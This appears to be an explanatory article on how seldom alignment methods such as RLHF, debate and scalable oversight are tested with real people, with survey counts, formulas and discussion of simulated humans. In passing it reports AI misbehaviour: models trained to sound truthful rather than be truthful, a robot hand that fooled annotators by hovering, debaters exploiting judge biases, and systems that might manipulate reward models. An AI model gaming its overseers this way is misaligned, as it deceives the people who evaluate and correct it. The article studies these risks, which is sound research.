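# Why alignment techniques are so rarely validated with real human participants

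## What does it mean to test an alignment technique on people?

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system act as people intend, or for helping people check that it does. Nearly every such method involves a person who states a preference, grades an answer, checks a piece of work, or lives with the results of the system's advice. In experiments, a program called a simulated human often takes that person's place. The drawbacks of this substitution depend on the person's role.

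*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for psychologists and other social scientists to join alignment research, gives the example of a company that builds an assistant to advise people on where to go on holiday. The assistant is hard to teach because nobody can write down a formula for a good holiday. Later, its advice becomes hard to check, since it will know more about visas, flights and monsoons than the people who review its work.

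### Teaching the assistant

In preference learning, the company shows someone two answers to the same request, one proposing Alaska and one proposing Bali, asks which is better, and trains the assistant on thousands of these choices. People can use this method to teach the assistant because they can recognise a good answer even when they couldn't have written it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for neural networks learning Atari games and simulated robot movements. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network learned to predict reward from their choices. At the same time, the system adjusted its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as it could, and people compared new pairs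 of clips from that behaviour.

That separate network is a reward model: a model that learns to predict which outputs a judge would prefer. In its usual form it gives each answer a single score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a judge picks one over the other:

$$P(\text{Bali over Alaska}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{Bali}} - r_{\text{Alaska}})}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that each will win half the verdicts. If Bali leads by one point, the model predicts that it will win 73% of them, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the verdicts people gave as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

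Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the version of this that shaped modern chatbots. The idea is older than the name. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two independent papers of 2011 on "preference-based" reinforcement learning. Lambert breaks RLHF into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to answer requests at all.
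2. They collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

By the third step, the reward model has replaced people as the judge. It imperfectly approximates their judgments, so if a model is trained too hard against it, the reward score keeps rising while real quality falls. This failure is called over-optimisation.

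### Checking an assistant that knows more than its judge

RLHF relies on annotators, the people developers pay to label data, to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose an assistant tells a user that their new passport will arrive before their flight. An annotator who knows nothing about passport offices can only reward the answer that sounds right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

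Scalable oversight methods let a less capable judge supervise a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as how to make a limited amount of human oversight go far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these protocols in production. Evidence about them therefore has to come from experiments.

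The best-known proposal is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game. Two AI systems receive the same question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Asked where someone should go on holiday, for example, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know either place or hear every argument about them, because she can follow one line of dispute to a point she can settle. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper calls empirical.

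To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a version without one. The usual choice is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. They describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because the judge faces one unreliable expert with nobody to contradict it.

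### Four jobs for a person

A person can supply the training labels. In this role, she picks Bali over Alaska, her choice is used to train the reward model, and nobody asks her afterwards how things turned out.

She can judge outputs. After training, the company shows her answers from the old assistant and the new one and asks which she likes better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the model InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used one team of about 40 contractors both to rank the outputs that trained the reward model and to compare the finished model's answers with others in the main evaluation. The model might have merely learned those contractors' tastes, so Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had produced no training data. These new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a related check,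 reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels had trained them and 69.6% of the choices of annotators whose labels had not. This is decent evidence that the result carries over to other annotators, but it doesn't cover customers. The contractors, as the paper acknowledges, "are not the users who generated the prompts", and could misread what a customer wanted.

She can be an overseer whom the method is supposed to help. The company gives her a piece of passport advice, sometimes with a debate to read, and measures how accurately she judges whether the advice is right. Bowman and colleagues describe a design for this called sandwiching, inspired by an earlier proposal from Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model already beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and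 experts grade the outcome only at the end. In the paper's own small trial, an existing answer key replaced the experts, and most participants did better chatting with an unreliable assistant than they or the assistant did alone.

Finally, she can be the user who takes the holiday. The test should then measure whether she was glad of the holiday, or at least made a sound decision, and a contractor reading the transcript can only guess at that.

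A human participant is someone whose own judgments or behaviour the experiment measures. An annotator produces labels and need not be the subject of the study. The same person making the same click can be either one, depending on the research question, and a paper's wording doesn't reliably show which. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which presents an alignment test, recruited 100 people through the survey platform Prolific to rate its scenarios for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. It calls them participants. Their ratings provide useful support for the test materials, but in the test itself the models converse with simulated users.

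A paper can therefore use thousands of human labels without ever testing whether its method helps anyone. Most often, researchers use a new algorithm to train a model on an existing set of human comparisons, then have a language model grade the results, so no human sees the outputs. Lambert observes that AI feedback is now more common in evaluating models than in training them.

### Programs that stand in for people

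Simulated humans come in five main kinds.

- A scripted teacher computes its preferences from a reward function the experimenters already know. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for preference learning on such teachers, some with deliberate flaws such as short-sightedness or random slips, because trying every candidate algorithm on real people would be too slow.
- A reward model can serve as ground truth, so that its score counts as real quality by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had one large "gold-standard" reward model label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and watched the gold score rise and then fall as they optimised against the small ones.
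- A model judge is a language model that rates outputs or decides debates in place of a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set 507 people and a range of model judges to work on the same debates, and the title gives the outcome.
- A weaker model as overseer is a model judge that experimenters pick for its limits, so that the gap between it and the system it checks imitates the gap between a person and a superhuman system. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weak model's task is to label a stronger model's answers for use as a training reward.
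- A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with the system under test. The authors of *PRISM-X* (2026) gave GPT-4o the profile of each of their human participants and had it either rank that person's transcripts or hold fresh conversations of its own and rank those.

People can also stand in for the AI. In 2019 no AI system could debate in natural language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments in which people played every role, including the debaters. Michael and colleagues later ran a similar experiment, using debaters from New York University's debate team as proxies for a future AI. Experiments with human debaters still provide a real test of the human judge.

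### Which claims need people as evidence

Some alignment claims need no human participants. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge in a debate with an arbitrary efficient algorithm and proved that, with optimal play, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A judge who directly checks a single system's answer can settle only questions in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

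Their prime-number example shows where debate gets its power. One debater states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie below half of it. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then splits that half and states new counts. For a bound of a hundred digits, some 330 halvings narrow the dispute to one number, so the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later cut the computation the honest side needs from an exponential number of steps to a polynomial one, and theorists are still extending this research in work such as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). Because these results are mathematical proofs, no experiment on people could strengthen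 or weaken them.

Irving and colleagues wrote that whether debate works with humans "requires extensive testing and analysis". One reason, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), is that the way a debater presents truthful evidence can change how a human overseer interprets it, which computational guarantees don't account for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes, only as an intuition, that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. A judge above the threshold sheds biases and reaches conclusions she could not have reached alone, while debaters learn to exploit the biases of a judge below it, which makes her judgment worse. According to the paper, it is unclear which side of the threshold people fall on.

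Researchers can also measure a model's internals without participants. To test whether a pattern of activity inside the holiday assistant predicts when it will recommend a hotel despite having evidence against it, they need the network and a set of cases with known answers. They need auditors if they also want to test whether the pattern helps an auditor catch bad advice.

The need for human participants is less clear when a company plans to have a weak model label a strong model's answers with no person in the loop. The weak model is then the overseer, so testing it on problems with known answers is a direct test, and adding people would measure something else. But this objection covers fewer cases than it seems to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that scalable oversight, which breaks hard tasks into easier ones, still leaves people some fuzzy judgment calls.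 Results from the weak model also provide little evidence about human overseers, though papers often present them as if they applied to people.

Two kinds of claim can only be tested with people. The first is that a method helps a judge make better decisions, which requires comparing her decisions with the method to her own, or a similar person's, without it. Carro and colleagues asked each person for an answer before and after the debate, so that they would not mistake the person's existing knowledge for an effect of the debate. The second is that an assistant serves its users better, which requires users with something of their own at stake and a measurement taken after they have acted on the advice.

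## How often are real people tested?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many alignment papers include a test on people, so the share is unknown. But researchers have counted human studies in neighbouring fields, including two that overlap with alignment: language generation, and preference learning for robots and games. In both, about half of the papers or somewhat fewer involve people at all. The share is much lower if authors and experts don't count as participants, or if only people who would use the method do.

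### The closest thing to a census

In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on fitting language systems to human preferences and values. They searched computational-linguistics papers and preprints for title words such as "alignment", "feedback" and "preferences", screened the results, and followed up the references. Two of them screened the same 70 papers and agreed on 82%. Fifty of the 95 papers trained large language models, and almost all of those used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both.

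This is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that alignment researchers seldom involve people. Kirk and colleagues set out to review work that uses human feedback, so their sample was less likely to include methods that relied on programs throughout. Their count also combines training with evaluation, so it would include a team that bought preference labels but graded its model with an automatic score. Their search ended in February 2023, before model judges became common. At least 13 of the papers relied on their own authors for some of the human work, such as writing prompts or rating outputs. In a 2022 paper by Scheurer and colleagues, two authors supplied the feedback and two others did the human evaluation.

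*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) covers a much broader set of 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022). McKee used a language model to check each paper, in pieces of about 1,000 characters, for new data collected from people, including annotators. It flagged 838 papers, or 8.8%. McKee removed a few false positives after spot checks but gives no error rate. Most papers at these conferences have no reason to involve people (testing a faster optimiser, for example, doesn't require them), so the 8.8% figure can't be used as an estimate for alignment research. It does show that new human data of any kind is unusual at the big machine-learning conferences, where much alignment work appears.

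Studies with human participants are much more common in some other parts of computer science. According to *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), 74.1% of the 2024 and 2025 papers at IEEE VIS, a leading conference on data visualisation, involved human participants. In earlier counts for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, about 90% of papers included a study or evaluation. At the original Vis conference, the share of papers with human participants started at 10 to 30% and had passed half by 2012.

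### Language generation

Chatbot alignment mostly concerns open-ended text, so papers on language generation are the best available proxy. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) started with 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions about each paper, and the majority answer stood unless a fourth model corrected it. The final analysis covers 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. It excludes tasks like coding, where running the output shows whether it is right. Human evaluation here means people assessed the outputs using a guideline.

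The share of the papers that included human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share that used model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a model judge, compared the judge's ratings with human ones.

Over the six years, 254 of the 679 papers with a model judge compared its ratings with human ratings. Another 179 had both kinds of ratings but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of those 179, the people and the model had rated at least one of the same qualities, so the authors already had much of what they needed to check the model against people.

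Eleven researchers labelled 110 of the papers by hand to measure the error in these figures. They agreed with the software about human evaluation on 90% of the papers and about model judges on 95%. The software missed none of the papers with human evaluation, but a quarter of those it flagged did not qualify, mostly because they were not about language generation. A later filter removed many of these. The true rate of human evaluation is therefore, if anything, a little below the published one.

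In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a steeper fall. They started with 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 at five conferences, three of which Yang and colleagues also covered. They selected papers on long-form generation (free-form text other than translation and code) by keyword and then by a majority vote of three language models. The models also judged whether human annotators had assessed the outputs. Adding up the paper's counts by year gives the following shares.

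| Year | Long-form generation papers | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

At ACL, the share fell from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289 papers) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). Apart from EMNLP, ACL was the largest conference present in all three years.

The number of papers with a human evaluation nearly doubled in two years, and such papers remained about a fifth of everything these conferences published. But the number of long-form papers almost tripled, and most of that growth came from papers without human evaluation. Between 2024 and 2025, the field added 1,147 long-form papers but only 299 papers with human evaluation.

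These counts contain errors too. Mei and colleagues hand-checked 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for lack of human evaluation, and found that three did include it. Of 356 accepted papers, 72 failed at least one of the two criteria on a full reading. If all 72 failed because they had no human evaluation, correcting for both errors would lower the 2025 share from 43% to about 38%. There would still be a drop from 2024 unless the models were much worse at detecting human evaluation in 2025 papers than in 2024 papers.

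The decline is also recent. After adjusting for task, conference and the use of a model judge, Yang and colleagues estimated that a 2025 paper was 14% less likely than a 2020 paper to include human evaluation, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% less likely to no difference. None of the years from 2021 to 2024 differed reliably from 2020. Each dataset shows only one year of clear decline, which could prove temporary.

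Papers that used a model judge were 28% more likely to also include human evaluation than papers that didn't. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that judges are not simply replacing people. But the comparison group includes papers that used only automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference answer. The figure therefore doesn't show how researchers who used a judge would have evaluated their work without one.

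Researchers also collect some of the human ratings only to check a model judge. Mei and colleagues found that 4% of papers at EMNLP 2023 used both people and a model judge to rate the same quality, compared with 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

Whether a paper includes human evaluation depends more on the task it studies than on the year it was published. Papers on translation and question answering were about half as likely as others to include it, while those on dialogue and summarisation were about 15% more likely. Dialogue is the closest of these tasks to what an AI assistant does, so researchers who build chatbots may use human evaluation more often than language generation researchers do on average.

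A paper can count as a "yes" in these counts with very little human testing. Among papers that gave a number, the median was three annotators. Of the papers that described their annotators, half used people they called domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used their own authors. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, 26 dealt with safety or jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards). All 284 were in the sample because they had human evaluation, so this doesn't show how many safety papers lack it.

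### Preference learning for robots and games

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) contains the most direct count of how often an alignment technique is tested on real people. Alongside a new preference-learning algorithm, Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies from 2012 to 2024 and checked whether each had tested its algorithm on people other than its authors. They found the studies through Google searches and through citations of well-known papers, and excluded preprints, pure theory and anything on large language models. They give no error rate for the survey.

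The list has 22 entries marked yes and 23 marked no. One 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears under both, so 21 or 22 of the 44 papers, about half, count as yes.

Of the 22 studies with people, 18 report the number of participants, which ranges from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Six of those studies had ten people or fewer. The four that don't report a number include the 2017 Atari and robotics paper by Christiano and colleagues. Muslimani and Taylor also report that only 41% of the studies with people included non-experts. That is nine papers, or a fifth of the survey.

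The entries marked "no" include several that other researchers build on. Among them are PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm designed to learn from fewer human comparisons; RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, which extend it; and B-Pref, the benchmark of scripted teachers. Muslimani and Taylor themselves used PEBBLE and its three extensions as baselines. A new algorithm can thus outperform all four even though none of the papers that introduced them showed that they work with outside participants.

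This survey covers too few papers, chosen too informally, to support a precise percentage. It is still the best evidence on the original form of preference learning. Because it omits language models, its results can't be combined with the language-generation counts.

### Explainable AI as a comparison

Explainable AI is a useful test case because its methods are supposed to make a system's decisions understandable to people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers in the field, of which 253 had terms for human testing in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers in the field, included some form of human study.

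The real figure is at least 0.7% and probably far higher. Suh and colleagues searched abstracts for "human" or "user" beside words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", and did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms left out "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not match. McKee found that many authors disclose human data only in their methods or results, sometimes in one sentence, and a search of abstracts would miss those papers too.

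Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Smaller surveys they cite found higher rates of human testing. Nauta and colleagues reported that, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five evaluated a method with actual users. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. One in five is a better estimate than 0.7%, at least for leading conferences, but it is still low for a field whose subject is human understanding.

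The papers that Suh and colleagues did read provide firmer evidence. Of the 237 on-topic papers with terms for human testing in the title or abstract, 109 had no human study. Some authors argued that their method needed no test because it was explainable by design. Others had trained their system on data from people or compared its output with human labels. Alignment researchers do much the same when they train a model on human preference data without testing it on anyone. A count based on words like "human feedback" would therefore overstate how often they test on people.

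### Safety evaluations

Developers also run safety evaluations on finished models, in which people mostly serve as raters or attackers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) sorts these evaluations into three layers. The first examines what a model can do and produce, the second what happens to people who interact with it, and the third its effects on institutions and society. First-layer tests were the main approach at the time. By the paper's definition, the second layer always requires human participants, because it measures their experience. Simulating participants is, according to the paper, too immature a method to support responsible decisions.

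Little seems to have changed since. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as a mix of fixed benchmarks, third-party ratings, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Google, for instance, asked specialists to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their judgments help to measure the model but don't show what a person could do with its answers.

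Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Their review lists nine public experiments, as of January 2026, in which people attempted such tasks or safe stand-ins for them. Five are from Anthropic and two from Meta. Four have no reported sample size, one had 15 teams, and the other four had between 24 and 100 participants each.

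These experiments measure misuse, so they don't show that any alignment technique works. They are still informative, because testing a claim about helping human overseers also requires comparing people with and without an AI system. The reviewers don't give the total number of safety evaluations, so nine can't be converted to a percentage.

### What counts as testing on people

Whether a study counts as involving real participants can depend on the definition. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used human ratings, so they meet the loosest definition. They also mostly meet one that excludes authors as participants. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared the clips for nearly all the tasks, but an author did so for two simulated robots, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Muslimani and Taylor reasonably count the paper as involving real participants.

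The contractors' work does not meet a standard that requires people to use the method for its intended purpose. They followed the researchers' task descriptions, and the researchers measured success on the standard robot tasks with a reward function they already had. One simulated robot did learn from human comparisons to do a backflip, a goal with no existing reward function. But none of the contractors tried to teach a robot a goal of her own.

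The same is true of Muslimani and Taylor's study of 16 participants, even though they recruited people outside computer science and up to the age of 70. Participants watched pairs of two-second clips of a swinging pole and received written advice on which to prefer, such as the clip in which the pole swung higher. This is a fair test of the paper's claim that people's choices can convey a known goal to an algorithm. It can't show how well the method works with someone who has only a vague idea of what she wants, or who changes her mind on seeing the robot move.

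InstructGPT fails this test too, since its contractors were rating answers to other people's requests.

The best available guess at the share of alignment papers that include any human rating is 43%, the 2025 figure for language generation. This may be too high, because much alignment work appears at conferences like NeurIPS, where human data is rarer. The share is perhaps a fifth, based on the robotics survey, if participants must include non-experts who aren't authors of the paper.

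Nobody has counted how many alignment papers test a method on its intended users. The nearest guide is the one-in-five figure from explainable AI, and the share in alignment is probably lower. A researcher who calls a method explainable is making a claim about people and can expect someone to ask for a user study, whereas an alignment researcher can report only a higher reward or win rate.

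## What can a simulated human do that a real one cannot?

Even researchers with unlimited money would sometimes choose a simulated human over a real one. They can look up its preferences, have it repeat its judgments as often as they like, and set how good those judgments are. They can't do any of this with a real participant, and some well-known alignment results depend on it.

### A known right answer

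Suppose a woman teaches a simulated robot to walk by comparing pairs of short clips, and the robot learns to limp. Either she chose carelessly or the algorithm learned badly from good choices. Nobody can tell which, because her reward function isn't available to check her choices against. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey of RLHF to work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, so this problem affects all the work they cover.

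A scripted teacher removes the ambiguity. Experimenters hide its reward function from the algorithm and bring it back at the end to grade the robot. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues grade two robot-arm tasks by how often the robot succeeds. They grade two walking tasks by comparing the robot's return, meaning the total reward it collects, with that of a robot trained on the true reward:

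$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after learning from preferences}}{\text{average return after learning from the true reward}}$$

A score of 0.8 means that a robot earned a fifth less reward than it would have through direct training. If the simulated teacher made no mistakes, the loss comes from how the algorithm learns from comparisons.

Results also vary from run to run because these algorithms explore at random, so Lee and colleagues ran each test ten times. With two algorithms, six simulated teachers and four tasks, they needed 480 training runs, and each teacher followed the same rules in all of its runs. A human teacher would become practised and then bored over ten runs. Exact repetition requires a formula or a model whose weights the researchers keep, because a company can change or withdraw a model that researchers only reach over the internet.

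### How a scripted teacher chooses

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the larger total. Real people are less consistent, so many simulations add an element of chance. They give each option a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, $e^{bR}$, and the teacher picks each option in proportion to its weight:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{bR_A}}{e^{bR_A} + e^{bR_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(R_A - R_B)}}$$

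Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{bR_A}$ gives the second. R is the true reward, and b, the "rationality constant", sets how closely the teacher's choices follow it. If A's reward is higher by 1, the teacher picks A with probability 0.5 at b = 0, 0.73 at b = 1, and 0.99 at b = 5.

At b = 1, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models normally use to predict people's choices. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF therefore assumes some hidden reward function governs the feedback people give. This may be false for real people, but experimenters build the assumption into a scripted teacher, so the simulation can't show how well a method works when the assumption fails.

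It can fail in quite ordinary ways. Suppose A is the better of two chatbot answers by one point, but B is three sentences longer, and the rater gives half a point of credit for every extra sentence without noticing. To her, B is ahead by half a point:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(1 - 3 \times 0.5)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5b}}$$

| b | Chance of picking A, rater who follows the true reward | Chance of picking A, rater who also rewards length |
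|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The original formula can't reproduce the last two figures in the right-hand column with any b of zero or more. A has the higher true reward, so b times the difference is never negative, and the probability of choosing A never drops below 0.5. The formula can model an erratic rater, but not one who consistently prefers the worse answer. A higher b makes the rater who rewards length less accurate, because she applies her mistaken standard more reliably.

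This matters for judging algorithms because more data reduces random error but not bias. If 101 raters each pick A with probability 0.73, A wins the majority vote almost every time, but if that probability is 0.38, A wins less than 1% of the time. An algorithm that handles noise by collecting more labels would do well with the scripted teacher but would learn from the biased raters to write longer answers.

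*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the formula to test an interface in simulation before testing it with people. The interface breaks long chatbot answers into separate claims to make the answers easier to compare. In the simulation, a language model scored the texts, and the formula turned the scores into choices at levels of b from 0 to 10. The researchers chose simulation partly because it let them set an annotator's ability directly, which is hard to do with people. Every version of the method beat comparing the full texts when b was below 2, but the benefit levelled off above 3.

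They then recruited 160 people, whose accuracy rose from 61.6% with an ordinary interface to 66.3% with the new one. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded participants who were fully certain of their answers, which fits the simulation's prediction that unsure annotators would benefit most. But the new interface also added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, which the simulation could not measure. Shi and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to simulated annotators giving every claim equal weight, whereas people concentrate on some claims and skim others.

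Before either test, the researchers removed pairs of answers that differed by more than 30 words, because people may favour longer answers. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the interface, but it means neither test covered raters who reward length.

### Teachers with deliberate flaws

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, to make scripted teachers more like people. They said earlier studies had simulated people as giving perfect preferences. B-Pref kept that perfect teacher and added five others, each with one modification.

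| Teacher | How it responds to a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks by the formula above, with b = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to choose if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Counts each moment 0.9 times as much as the one after it |

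The Mistake teacher picks the better clip 90% of the time, so its errors average out with enough data. The Myopic teacher is closer to a real bias because it makes the same wrong choice every time it sees a given pair. For example, it prefers a clip that earns 1 point on the last step to one that earns 3 points twenty steps before the end, because it discounts the 3 points to 3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.36.

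This only partly fixes the problem, because all six teachers respond only to the task's reward. They don't tire, change their minds about what they want, or get impressed by a movement that looks skilful but achieves nothing. Lee and colleagues accepted that each flaw alone might not match real behaviour, and suggested that other researchers combine several. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator, instead uses language models to play the annotators.

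Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. For a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better results than Oracle, which suggests that forcing a teacher to choose between near-equal clips can do harm. Experimenters would struggle to isolate that effect in people, because their other habits would also affect their choices.

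A method that fails with the Mistake teacher will probably fail with people too, since people also make mistakes. Success with all six teachers is much weaker evidence that the method would work with people.

### A reward model as the truth

Nobody can write down a reward function for good chatbot answers, so a scripted teacher has no way to score them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model as the simulated human, which let them measure over-optimisation precisely.

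The gold model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters. The smaller reward models trained on its labels, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In one of the paper's two methods, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a request, the proxy picks its favourite, and the gold model scores that pick. A larger n means harder optimisation against the proxy. The paper measures this pressure as a distance, d, between the picked answers and the language model's usual ones:

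$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The gold score then followed a simple curve, with α and β fitted to the data:

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Quality improves at first, while the α term dominates. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before quality fell.

Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held for n up to 60,000. This is an unusually strong test for machine learning, where researchers often fit a curve to all of their data and don't test it further. Gao and colleagues couldn't realistically have run this test with human annotators, who would have had to rate enough answers to locate a curve precisely for each proxy, often to detect small differences.

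They also conceded that the gold model differs from people in several ways. The main one is that a person's label may not match what they want. In the 2017 experiments, a robotic hand learned to hover where it only appeared to be grasping a ball, and annotators approved. A person can regret that approval, but the gold model's label is correct by definition. The setup therefore measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and human intent.

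A second concern is that the gold model and the proxies might be too similar. They share an architecture and were trained on similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. If both score confident nonsense too highly, training will produce more of it while the gold score keeps rising, and real quality could start to fall earlier than the curve predicts. The gold model also matched its own annotators imperfectly, since the InstructGPT reward models predicted only about 72% of the annotators' choices. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for AI systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

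Other researchers adopted the setup to look for remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it to study combining several reward models. It explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. This makes the gold model harder to copy, but it doesn't remove blind spots that both networks acquired from the same kind of text.

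### Imitating a gap that does not exist yet

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (Bowman et al.) explains that scalable oversight is hard to study with today's AI systems because it is often unnecessary and cumbersome for them. The paper's sandwiching design uses real people, but it only works on tasks where the model is more capable than those people and less capable than an expert. If a weak model takes the person's place, experimenters can make the gap in ability between the overseer and the model being overseen as wide as they like.

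Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The large model might simply have copied the mistakes. The researchers hoped instead that it already had a good grasp of the task from its earlier training, so that even flawed labels would be enough to show it what to do. They measured this as the "performance gap recovered":

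$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on true labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Training on weak labels worked much less well for learning human preferences between chatbot answers, recovering only 30 to 40% of the gap even with two aids, one of which relied on the true labels.

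Burns and colleagues listed as an advantage of the design that it "does not require working with humans". They also described two ways in which it may be too easy. First, future AI systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may learn to reproduce a human supervisor's errors, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating small language models. Second, GPT-4 had read a lot of human writing on tasks like the ones in the experiment, but a superhuman system may have abilities that nobody demonstrated to it. More generally, small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people. They suggested checking whether results are similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest models.

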